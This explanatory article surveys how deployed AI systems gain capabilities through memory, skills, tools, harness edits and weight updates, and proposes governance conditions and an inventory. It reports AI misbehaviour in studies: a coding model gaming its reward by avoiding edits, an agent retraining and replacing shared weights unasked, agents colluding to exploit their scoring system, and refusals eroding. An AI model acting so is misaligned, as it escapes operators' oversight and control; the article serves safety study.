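# Bounding capability growth in AI systems that change after deployment

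## What changes after deployment, and what it means to bound it

Some AI systems keep changing after release. They store memories of past sessions, write procedures for later use, revise the software around the model, or alter the model itself. Any of these changes can make the system more capable than it was when testers examined it before release. Bounding capability growth means trying to keep such changes within limits that people have set in advance and can check.

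In the usual lifecycle of a machine-learning system, a developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are fixed once training stops, which leaves little room for capabilities to grow after deployment. Evaluators test the fixed model, the developer decides whether to release it, and every user gets the same model. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind this process, which is that the same query draws on the same distribution of outputs no matter who sends it or when. If that holds, a test result from March still describes the system in September, and changing the system takes a deliberate act, such as a new training run, which is also the natural occasion for new tests.

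Even research on continual learning, which studies how models can keep learning, mostly stayed within this picture. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) identifies three assumptions in the classical work. They are that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights carry what the model has learned, and that updates come from gradient-based optimisation, which adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error. The survey reports that all three are becoming less true. Systems now learn during use and build up capability in stores outside the weights, and some change by editing text or code, without gradients.

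A test before release then covers less than it used to. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives the example of a model that passes an audit of its ability to help someone build a biological weapon and is then deployed in a pharmaceutical company or a university lab, where ordinary use slowly adds to its capabilities. The audit would still be correct about the version the auditors tested, but nobody would be running that version any more.

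### Levels of learning after release

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where adaptation happens, which also determines how long the adaptation lasts. The context window in the table is the text a model can process at one time.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No adaptation | A model that answers each query independently |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | A chat with many turns |
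| Storage-based | An external store that the system can write to and read | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, stored skills |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | Weights that adjust to experience in use |

They also describe a system as having an internal state *z* and drawing its response to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* stays at its starting value, so the response depends only on *x*. At the other levels *z* depends on what has happened so far, so two copies that were identical at release can answer the same question differently after a month with different users. A single product may combine levels by learning in context, keeping a store and adjusting its weights.

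Most changes at the storage level happen in the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and control loop. Memory here means stored text that the harness can show the model later. A skill is a stored procedure or piece of code that the system can reuse in later tasks. Both can change what the whole system achieves without changing the model's weights, much as good notes change what an employee gets done.

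An update is any change to a deployed system that persists into later use, whether to weights, memory, skills, tools or surrounding software. Learning within one session is not an update unless it is saved, because otherwise it disappears when the session ends. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) places the first opportunity for control at this saving step, where temporary context becomes influence that the system can reuse.

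Two further terms, continual learning and self-modification, overlap but differ in meaning. In a deployed system, continual learning is automatic adaptation to the system's own experience without a new release from the developer. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions from the provider. Self-modification is an update that the system itself proposes or carries out, such as writing itself a new skill, even if its weights don't change. Automatically retraining a model on its users' sessions is continual learning but not self-modification if the model neither proposes nor carries out the retraining. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "self-evolving" for agents whose changes come from their own experience, persist, and are at least partly self-initiated. It describes fully autonomous self-evolution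 as an aspiration, not the current norm.

### What is in use in late 2026

Storage-based learning is now common. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as under research. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) compares how agent products, including Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex and OpenClaw, handle skills, and finds that they differ in how a revised skill becomes available for later tasks. According to Harrington, Saxena and colleagues in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), the field largely treats continual learning as context management, meaning choosing what to include in the context of a model whose weights stay fixed.

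The main obstacle to live weight updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described experimental continual learners as nowhere near the scale of a consumer product for this reason. Forgetting is also a safety problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, so learning during deployment could erode it along with old skills.

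The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported in late November on a model that edited some of its own 27 billion weights and gained at most 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody had yet replicated the work. The preprint calls for a person to approve every model made in this way.

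One commercial case falls between the categories. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and can release a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as often as every five hours. The team tests each checkpoint for significant regressions before release, so Composer differs from a model that drifts separately for each user with nobody checking it. At that pace, however, evaluation gets only a fraction of five hours, compared with the weeks or months that the frozen lifecycle allowed.

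### Capability, tendency and authority

"The system has changed" can mean several things, and a test for one kind of change may not detect the others. Capability is what a system can do when it is properly set up and tries. Tendency is what it is inclined to do in practice (Pacchiardi and colleagues say "propensity"). Authority covers the permissions, credentials and resources it is allowed to use.

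Composer is a clear example of a change in tendency alone. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to code, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because code it never wrote could not lower its reward. Left uncorrected, this habit sharply reduces how often the model edits. Cursor's engineers noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward. Nothing in their account suggests that the model had become worse at editing, so a test that asked it to make an edit and scored the result could well have shown no change.

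Authority lies outside the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, notes that an improved model does not automatically acquire broader permissions. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) makes this a rule: "creating capabilities must not confer authority". Products apply the rule differently. *Harnessing Agent Skills* compares Claude Code and Copilot CLI, which consider what a skill declares about itself when setting permissions, with Codex, which sets controls on the host machine or resource, with no documented input from the skill. Either arrangement could work, as long as a skill's own declaration is not enough to grant whatever it asks for.

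However, a system's risk can still grow when its authority stays constant, because a system that already has wide permissions can do more in the world with every skill that helps it use them better.

### One skill, two histories

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software firm runs a coding assistant that keeps notes on each project and writes its own skills. An automatic job retrains the assistant's weights each week on that week's sessions.

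A developer asks an AI assistant to repair a failing test. The assistant works out that the test database has an outdated structure. It writes a script that reads the database's address from a configuration file, deletes every table at that address, builds new ones and runs the test again. The test passes. The assistant saves the script as a skill with the description "use when database tests fail".

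In the first history, saving the script creates only a candidate. The firm has an update gate, a procedure for deciding whether to adopt a proposed update. The gate logs the script, the session it came from, the version of the model that wrote it and the permissions it needs. Testers then run the script in an isolated copy of the firm's systems, and it works. When they run it again with the rest of the skill library installed, they find a conflict with an older skill, which copies a customer's live configuration into the workspace to reproduce bugs. If the new script runs after that skill, it deletes the customer's live database. The testers add a check that the address belongs to a test server. The engineer responsible for the databases approves the corrected skill for test servers only, with a credential that gives access to nothing else. The firm keeps the previous version of the library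 and tags every session that uses the new skill, so that the weekly retraining can exclude those sessions if the skill causes problems.

In the second history, the script goes into a folder as a skill. The next time a database test fails, the harness matches the failure to the skill's description and loads the skill. Forty sessions use it that week, the tests pass in all forty, and the retraining job treats them as successes. By Monday the model tends to rebuild databases whether or not the skill is loaded. Some weeks later, a developer who has been reproducing a customer's bug asks for help with a failing test, and the model rebuilds the database, erasing the customer's records. The firm deletes the skill, but the records are still lost and the model's tendency to rebuild databases remains in its weights.

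The script starts out as the same code in both histories, and for a while the assistant's capability grows by about the same amount. A benchmark comparison in the first week would show no meaningful difference between the two assistants. The histories differ in what the firm knows about the change and what it can still do about it.

The second history can happen without malice or much carelessness. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) observes that evolving skills, unlike conventional software packages, may enter later runs without explicit human review, so a skill's behaviour can stop matching what people trusted when it was published. The problem with the older skill is also realistic. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that one plausible-looking package can complete a harmful capability whose other parts are already spread across the installed packages.

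### Four conditions of governed change

Four conditions separate the first history from the second.

1. The operator has recorded the update: what changed, when, out of which session, and on top of which version.
2. The operator has tested the changed system before general use, together with everything already installed.
3. Someone entitled to decide has authorised the update, for stated uses and with stated permissions.
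4. The operator can reverse the update, along with whatever later updates took from it.

Each of the four does something the others cannot. Without a record, nobody knows what a test result applies to or what to restore. Without tests, an approver has only a description to go on. Without authorisation, even a well-tested skill may reliably do something the firm never wanted its assistant to do. And if there is no way to undo a change, the other three have to be right the first time.

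Testing is the condition that people most easily believe they have met. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists research systems that check a skill before they keep it. Memento-Skills uses unit tests (small automatic checks of a piece of code) with rollback, which restores an earlier version, and SkillWeaver generates tests and debugs against them. Such checks mostly establish that a skill does its job, and the database script did its job forty times. To stop it, a test would have had to check what else the script does, and in which surroundings. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with robots and other embodied agents, separates producing a capability from admitting it into the running system, because the same candidate may be acceptable in simulation and unacceptable in a space shared with people.

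Reversing a change may not undo all its effects. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cautions that skills, workflows or successor systems derived from an unsafe source may remain affected after the source is removed. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* says that rollback covers only the effects its recovery mechanism was built to cover, and argues for authorisation and for physical or spending limits where actions have serious consequences. Restoring the customer's records, for example, requires a backup of the database, because old versions of the skill library don't contain them.

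No standard sets out these four conditions, but recent papers propose similar ones. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* argues that better capability is not enough to justify an update, and that the decision must also weigh the scope of the modification, safety evidence, authorisation and recoverability. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* sets requirements for provenance, scope, authority, rollback, privacy and budget. It usefully specifies that a candidate must meet all of them before anyone compares how helpful it is, so helpfulness cannot make up for failing one.

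The obvious objection is that review takes too much time. If the firm has 200 developers and the assistant writes two skills a week for each, the gate receives 400 candidates a week. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 200 hours, or five people working full time. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard testing after every adaptation as infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user, so they propose evaluating the path that a system takes over time. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) concludes instead that a system that creates, modifies and combines skills automatically must also audit those operations automatically, with a log entry each time it adds, refines, merges, splits or removes a skill. Some automation looks unavoidable, but it means relying partly on the checking software instead of the reviewers, so that software needs testing too.

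### Three meanings of a bound

"Bounded capability growth" has no settled definition, and writers use "bounded" for several related ideas. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, place "bounded self-refinement" at one end of a range that runs to autonomous research loops. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports on "bounded, governed self-modification", where the bounds are rules that the system cannot alter, a limited space of permitted changes, explicit validation and an audit trail. In its very small experiment, AI models wrote a procedure for combining the judgments of six decision modules on six proposals, then modified it once. The modified procedure accepted three proposals instead of two and left the declared rules intact. Because the experiment covered only one modification, it does not show what the cumulative effect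 of a thousand would be.

A bound on capability growth could mean at least three things.

A bound could be a ceiling on what the system can do. The firm might require that the coding assistant never become able to break into other people's systems unaided, and stop all updates if a test shows it getting close. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proposes a more abstract ceiling, on capacity, which measures how rich a family of functions a learner can choose from. A cap on capacity keeps performance on past data statistically linked to performance on new data, but it does not rule out any particular dangerous ability, since a learner of modest capacity may still learn one harmful thing well.

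A bound could instead limit how fast the system changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a simple equation to show why speed might matter. Let *G* be the gap between the AI's capability and people's ability to control it, measured on the same scale. Over any period, the change in *G* equals the change in capability minus the change in control. If capability rises by 5 points while control rises by 3, the gap widens by 2. The paper notes that this equation follows from the definition of *G* and is no evidence that capability is in fact outrunning control. A common scale may also not exist, and a widening gap can be tolerable if control started well ahead of capability.

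Drift is the total difference that has accumulated between the running system and its approved baseline, the last version that the operator fully evaluated and authorised. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn in use, calls updates unbounded if they can carry the system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators examined. Limiting the speed of change does not prevent this on its own, since a measure that grows by 1 per cent a week grows by about 68 per cent in a year.

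The bound could instead be a limit on changes accepted without evidence. The system's capability could then grow by any amount and at any speed, provided that each change had enough evidence behind it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes the failure this limit would prevent as "self-modification that outruns the evidence needed to justify it". *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* suggests a corresponding guarantee, under which a revision is accepted only if validation on fresh data supports it with high probability. For the coding assistant, this would mean that no skill or retrained checkpoint is deployed on the basis of results it has already had a chance to fit.

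An assistant can satisfy any one of these bounds and fail the other two. With only a ceiling, it could jump to just below the limit overnight, with no evidence to support the change. With only a speed limit, it could slowly pass any level of capability, and with only an evidence requirement it could go just as far, provided each change had its evidence. The four conditions of governed change belong mostly to this last kind of bound. They determine how a change is admitted, so a firm that met all four every week for two years could still end up with an assistant far more capable than the one it first approved. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant has learned to do by then and what it has permission to access. The firm can judge this only if it has found every place where the system can change.

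## Listing the ways a system can gain capabilities

An operator who wants to keep a changing system within limits has to know every place where it can change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, offer a compact starting list. They describe an agent by four components:

*θ* = (*M*, *mem*, *T*, *W*)

*M* is the language model, *mem* the memory, *T* the set of tools, and *W* the workflow, meaning the order in which the agent takes its steps and combines their results. After task *i* the agent has a log of what it did, *τᵢ*, and some feedback, *rᵢ*. An update function *f* turns these into the next version of the agent:

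*θᵢ₊₁* = *f*(*θᵢ*, *τᵢ*, *rᵢ*)

The next task starts from whatever *f* writes, and the formula has no term for a person's approval. The list also leaves out the agent's permissions, which other software usually holds, and anything that several copies of the agent share. Skills also need their own entry because products store and load them separately from other memory.

For each way a system can gain capabilities, the operator needs to know what the system writes, when it reuses what it wrote, and what record remains. Experiments on research systems help answer all three questions, but many of them measure whether an agent still refuses harmful requests, which reflects its tendencies rather than its capabilities.

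### Memory

An agent's memory may hold facts about a user, a summary of a finished job or a strategy that worked. When a new task arrives, the harness searches this text and puts the closest matches into the context window. Anyone with access can read the stored entries, but the harness has to log each retrieval for an auditor to tell which entries were in the context window when the model gave a particular answer.

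Memory can raise an agent's scores, but less reliably than a single result suggests. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated two memory-based methods by running each several times and shuffling the tasks. They found that agent tests are already noisy, that a self-improving loop can amplify the noise, and that improvement depends heavily on task order. Earlier studies had often kept a default order that happened to work as a curriculum. Two copies of an agent can therefore do the same tasks in different orders and end up with different abilities, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

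Shao and colleagues tested how memory affects refusals in SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts (not the SEAgent discussed under weights). The agent worked for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. The researchers then placed the distilled strategies in its context and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the number of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 1 to 33. The weights had not changed, and the agent had built its memory by fixing ordinary bugs. Adding an instruction to treat memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

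In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of the cases. None did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the result shows that models can be misled this way, but not how often real histories would mislead them.

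They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its results collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The simulation was small, but it suggests that one new memory can matter more than dozens of earlier ones, so an operator who reviews only a sample of memories could miss the one that matters.

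### Skills and their combinations

The harness usually loads a skill whose description resembles the current task. If the system keeps old versions, the record can be good, with a file, a date and a library version.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, built a system that writes skills from failures. When enough failed tasks have accumulated, a language model reads their logs and writes short instructions. If *S_g* is the skill library in generation *g*, *D_g* the failures collected under it and *E* the model that writes skills, the next library is:

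*S_g₊₁* = *S_g* ∪ *E*(*S_g*, *D_g*)

The symbol ∪ means that the new skills are added to the old ones. The procedure removes nothing, so the library can only grow. It also records in each task log which generation of the library was in use at the time.

To test the system, Xia and colleagues wrote 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. The agent had to edit files, restructure data and write scripts while following house rules. The first part had 346 questions over 30 days, and its tasks grew harder over time. The second had 588 questions over 14 days and put more emphasis on rules. "Files passing" is the share of file tasks in which the output passed every automatic check.

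| Model and condition | Accuracy, 30 days | Files passing, 30 days | Accuracy, 14 days | Files passing, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no adaptation | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, no adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, skills and retraining | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

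These are gains in capability, at least on this benchmark. One case shows how a skill produces them. On day 2 the system wrote a rule that the agent should back up a file before changing it. On day 19 GPT-5.2 had to update a project board. Without the rule it overwrote the file and scored zero, and with the rule it made the backup and passed. Skills also helped in a very different setting, an automated research pipeline, where they cut the share of stages that the system had to repeat from 10.5 to 7.9 per cent.

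New skills also combine with old ones. If a library holds 50 skills and the harness loads three at a time, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible trios, and a 51st skill adds 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 more. Most trios are harmless, and many will never occur because the harness picks skills that resemble the task. But three skills may together allow something that none of them allows alone, and the system writes no new file when they are first loaded together. The session log is the only record of the combination, and only if it lists the skills loaded. Xia and colleagues measured the effect of the whole library, so their results do not identify which combinations helped or which might cause harm.

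### Tools and permissions

A tool is a function that the model can call, for instance to search a database or send a message. The system can install a tool from elsewhere or write one itself very quickly, and may then use it in any later task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. An operator who compares the system before and after a task will not see a tool that the agent made and discarded during it.

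Shao and colleagues tested what happens when an agent reuses a tool it has written. They built 25 cases, each with a harmless task followed by a similar but riskier one. For example, the agent might first have to unpack an ordinary archive, then receive one that an attacker had designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer when unpacked. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, with a range of 56 to 76 per cent.

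Some failures occurred because the tool itself was vulnerable, and others because the agent left out a check when using a sound tool. Claude 4 Sonnet failed in 68 per cent of cases, with vulnerable tools accounting for 28 percentage points and unsafe use of sound ones for 40. A firm that inspected only the tools would have missed more than half of these failures. Each model was tested on only 25 cases, so one case changes its failure rate by four percentage points and the differences between models mean little.

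Tools from outside were harder still to vet. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When they asked six models to turn these samples into tools, the most cautious model refused 27 of them (7.28 per cent). When explicitly told to judge the project's safety first, that model refused 69.0 per cent. These experiments measure how carefully agents adopt tools, but provide little evidence of how much more the agents can do with them.

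Permissions can extend what a system can do without changing anything inside it. Once an administrator issues a credential, adds the assistant to a user group or permanently approves a type of command, the assistant can use this access in any task that calls for it. The change is usually recorded in the organisation's access-control system, which is managed by a different team from the one that looks after the assistant. Comparing two versions of the assistant would therefore show no difference, even if it had gained write access to a production database it could previously only read. The inventory has to include this outside record as well as the assistant's own files.

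### Edits to the harness

Some systems go further and rewrite their own harness. The edits take effect in every run of the new version. They also leave a clearer record than any other path to new capabilities, because existing version control tools store each version of a file and show which lines changed.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent modify its own code while the weights of its model stayed fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each iteration then went as follows:

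1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive has a chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

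After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. It could view files by line and replace single passages, and it made several attempts at a task before a model chose the best one. The researchers also ran an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. When the first agent wrote all the modifications, the best result was 39.0 per cent, which supports the claim that self-modification mattered.

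The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations, an average gain of 0.375 percentage points per iteration, but progress was uneven. About half of the new agents could no longer edit code. Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, yet later descendants outscored all their predecessors. The gain from a single iteration would also have been hard to verify, because the score of an agent that solves half of 200 test tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, roughly nine times the average gain.

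The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate an agent's ability, because it is partly due to luck. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent of the full set. That is still about twice the first agent's 14.2 per cent, so the agent did improve, but by less than it had appeared to during the search.

A harness improved with one model can also make another model more capable. Zhang and colleagues developed their agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5 per cent in the evolved one. Their Polyglot harness, also developed with a different model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. How well a new model will perform in an evolved harness is therefore hard to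 predict from separate tests of the two.

Other self-editing agents show similar gains. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports a rise from 17 to 53 per cent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. A later system, described in The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, can also edit the part that proposes modifications. Its score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on Polyglot, and from 0.0 to 0.710 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. Guessing would get some of those predictions right, so the starting score of zero probably means that the first version failed to give usable answers. Part of that gain may just be learning to answer in the required form.

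*Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) adds another editable part, a predictor that estimates how a modification will affect each task before the system tests it. According to Xataka's *Los agentes de IA están aprendiendo a mejorar su propio software*, the starting agent solved about 16 per cent of 166 coding tasks held back from the search, agents evolved without the predictor solved about 22 per cent, and those evolved with it solved almost 30 per cent. An operator of such a system needs to list the code that does the work, the code that changes it, and the code that predicts whether a change will help. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

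Harness edits can also weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues used the AFlow method to optimise a workflow for harmless coding problems over 20 iterations. The resulting workflow looked safe, since it produced three answers and chose the best. On the same 160 requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

Most of the increase in successful attacks seems to come from the agent refusing fewer requests, with little sign of new skill at writing malware. Of all requests before the change, the agent attempted 100 − 36.3 = 63.7 per cent and succeeded on 54.4 per cent, so it succeeded in 54.4 / 63.7 = 85 per cent of its attempts. Afterwards, it succeeded in 83.1 / 94.4 = 88 per cent of its attempts. This comparison is rough, because the additional requests it attempted may be easier or harder than the earlier ones.

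### Weight updates

Retraining changes some or all of a model's weights, or adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the originals. The change affects every later answer, whatever the task. The operator may have the old and new weight files, the training data and a log of the job, but nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading the weight files. The training data and fresh tests are more informative.

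The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how much capability it adds. The Rio Times mentions an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a large model from OpenAI, changed 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* adds that Astra was fixing a known bug in a far smaller model, so the case does not show that Astra could improve a model of its own size.

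MetaClaw also retrains its model when the user is away. A scheduler starts training during the user's sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. When the user returns, the system pauses training and saves its progress. It trains only on tasks from after the latest change to the skill library, so that it does not penalise the model for mistakes that a new skill has already corrected. When training is complete, the system replaces the weights in use. The published procedure does not include a test between training and replacement.

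Retraining made the largest difference in the simulated workdays. Over the 30 days, skills alone left the share of files that passed every check at 2.0 per cent for Kimi-K2.5, while skills and retraining together raised it to 16.5 per cent. Accuracy reached 40.6 per cent, close to GPT-5.2's 41.1 per cent without adaptation. An operator who had classed Kimi-K2.5 as much the weaker model after its first test would no longer have been right on these tasks.

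The gains were uneven in other ways. In the 14-day part, the share of files that passed rose from about 9 per cent on the first four days to 100 per cent on days 12 and 14. In the longer part, the retrained model became slightly worse at multiple-choice questions as it improved at file tasks. On the hardest late days, scores fell to similarly low levels in all conditions. Xia and colleagues caution that they wrote the tasks themselves, so the size of the gains may not carry over to real work.

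Shao and colleagues examined how self-training affects safe behaviour. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns from solving them. A model with 7 billion weights refused 31.3 per cent of requests for malicious code before this training and 0.6 per cent afterwards. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers followed through 200 training steps, unlike the sudden collapse in the customer-service simulation. It declined even though the self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful.

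They also tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. It learns from its recent failures by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 test cases, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 15.8-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information, but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent for tasks involving tests meant to tell humans from machines. These category figures are rough because each category has an average of only 14 cases.

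The SEAgent result is hard to classify because an agent could complete more unsafe tasks either by refusing fewer of them or by becoming better at using a computer. Some of the increase in completed unsafe tasks clearly comes from fewer refusals. Before training, the agent declined to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, and after training it did so. The completion rate does not show how much of the rest comes from greater skill.

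Weights can also change when nobody has planned any training. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a system that used one model for two jobs. One instance powered an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented, and another powered the coding agent that maintained the application. Both loaded their weights from the same file. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as Qwen, which Alibaba lets anyone download and run.

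The application initially scored 0 per cent on kelp queries held back for testing. The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. They did not mention training or deployment, but the agent had access to the weights and the training software and could deploy a new model. It decided that the model was the cause, retrained it and replaced the shared file. This changed both the application and every future instance of the coding agent.

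Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely to when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular had set up the system so that the whole change was possible, so the study shows that an ordinary request can lead to retraining, but not how often it would at a typical company.

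The new model could also learn information that nobody had meant to teach it. The researchers had planted six invented pieces of information in the training material, and TechRadar reports that the new model could reproduce three of them, including a fake access key. In another experiment, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier.

An engineer may be allowed both to train a model and to deploy one. Irregular is concerned that an agent can combine these actions into a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. Irregular recommends controls on whether a task may include changing the model, and on how people evaluate and approve the new version.

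### State shared between instances

In Irregular's system, the shared weights carried a change from one instance to others. A shared memory, skill library or message board can do the same. One instance writes an entry, and another reads it and uses it immediately. If each instance logs only its own session, no single log shows where the idea came from. The store therefore has to record which instance wrote each entry and which instances later read it.

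Shared state can also combine work done by different instances. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests delegated work to one another to learn how to exploit the system that scored them. Testing one agent alone could miss what such a group can do.

### What the evidence leaves open

The clearest capability gains in these studies are on office tasks, programming and maths. The results on harmful requests mostly show weaker refusals or careless use of tools. None of the experiments establishes that a system learned to do something dangerous that its original model could not have done with its refusals removed. Lost refusals still matter because ordinary users can then get help that the model used to withhold, but they require a different test and remedy than a new capability does.

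None of these studies documents a product in ordinary use that gained a dangerous capability without its operator noticing. They describe experiments, except for the OpenAI incident, which grew out of the company's own tests. Cursor's Composer, the coding model that learned to put off risky edits, changed during commercial use, but the change was in tendency rather than capability, and the engineers caught it. The lack of a documented case is limited reassurance, since a gain that nobody noticed would go unreported.

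### An inventory for the coding assistant

The software firm with the coding assistant can now list what it has to watch. The list includes the assistant's harness because the firm's engineers edit it, even though the assistant does not.

| Path | What changes | When it comes back into use | Record the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes on each project | When a session on that project loads them | Version history, and a log of the notes loaded |
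| Skills | Scripts and their descriptions | When a task matches the description | Library version, and the session each skill came from |
| Combinations of skills | No file changes | When one session loads several skills | List of skills loaded in each session |
| Tools | Functions and installed packages | When the model calls them | Source, version and installation date |
| Permissions | Credentials and access rights | When an action requires them | The firm's access-control log |
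| Harness | Prompts, control loop, rules for loading skills | In every session after the change | Code history, with the name of the approver |
| Weights | The weekly checkpoint | In every answer from that checkpoint | Old and new checkpoints, and the sessions used for training |
| Shared state | Notes and skills that several developers' assistants use | When another instance reads them | Which instance wrote and which instances read each entry |

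One update can belong to several rows in turn. The database script began as a skill. The shared library then spread it to forty sessions, and the weekly retraining trained the habit into the weights. The script became destructive when it was combined with an older skill that copied a customer's configuration, and it could delete the records only because the assistant had access to a live database. If the firm keeps the eight records separately, without common session numbers, its engineers may be able to find each step but still not see that the steps are connected.

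The firm can test whether its list is complete by building a second assistant on a clean machine from the listed items alone. Both assistants then do the same tasks several times, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the two assistants' results consistently differ more than one assistant's results vary between runs, the list is probably missing something that affects the running system. The missing item could be a cached file, a setting on one developer's computer or a credential added by hand.

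## Why operators lose track of capabilities, and how to measure them again

A complete inventory shows the firm which parts of its coding assistant have changed, but not what the assistant can now do. To find out, the firm has to test the assistant again, and the right test depends on how the firm lost track.

### How a capability becomes unknown

The simplest case is a capability that nobody tested for. Before release, the firm checked whether the assistant could repair bugs and write secure code, but not whether it could guess passwords. Repeating those checks more carefully would not show whether it can.

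A system can also gain a capability after the test. For example, an assistant that could not move a database to a new structure in March might learn to do so in May.

Weak elicitation hides abilities that a system already has. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a system's full capability. If testers stop the assistant after ten minutes, or withhold a tool that its users have, they may record a failure caused by their own set-up.

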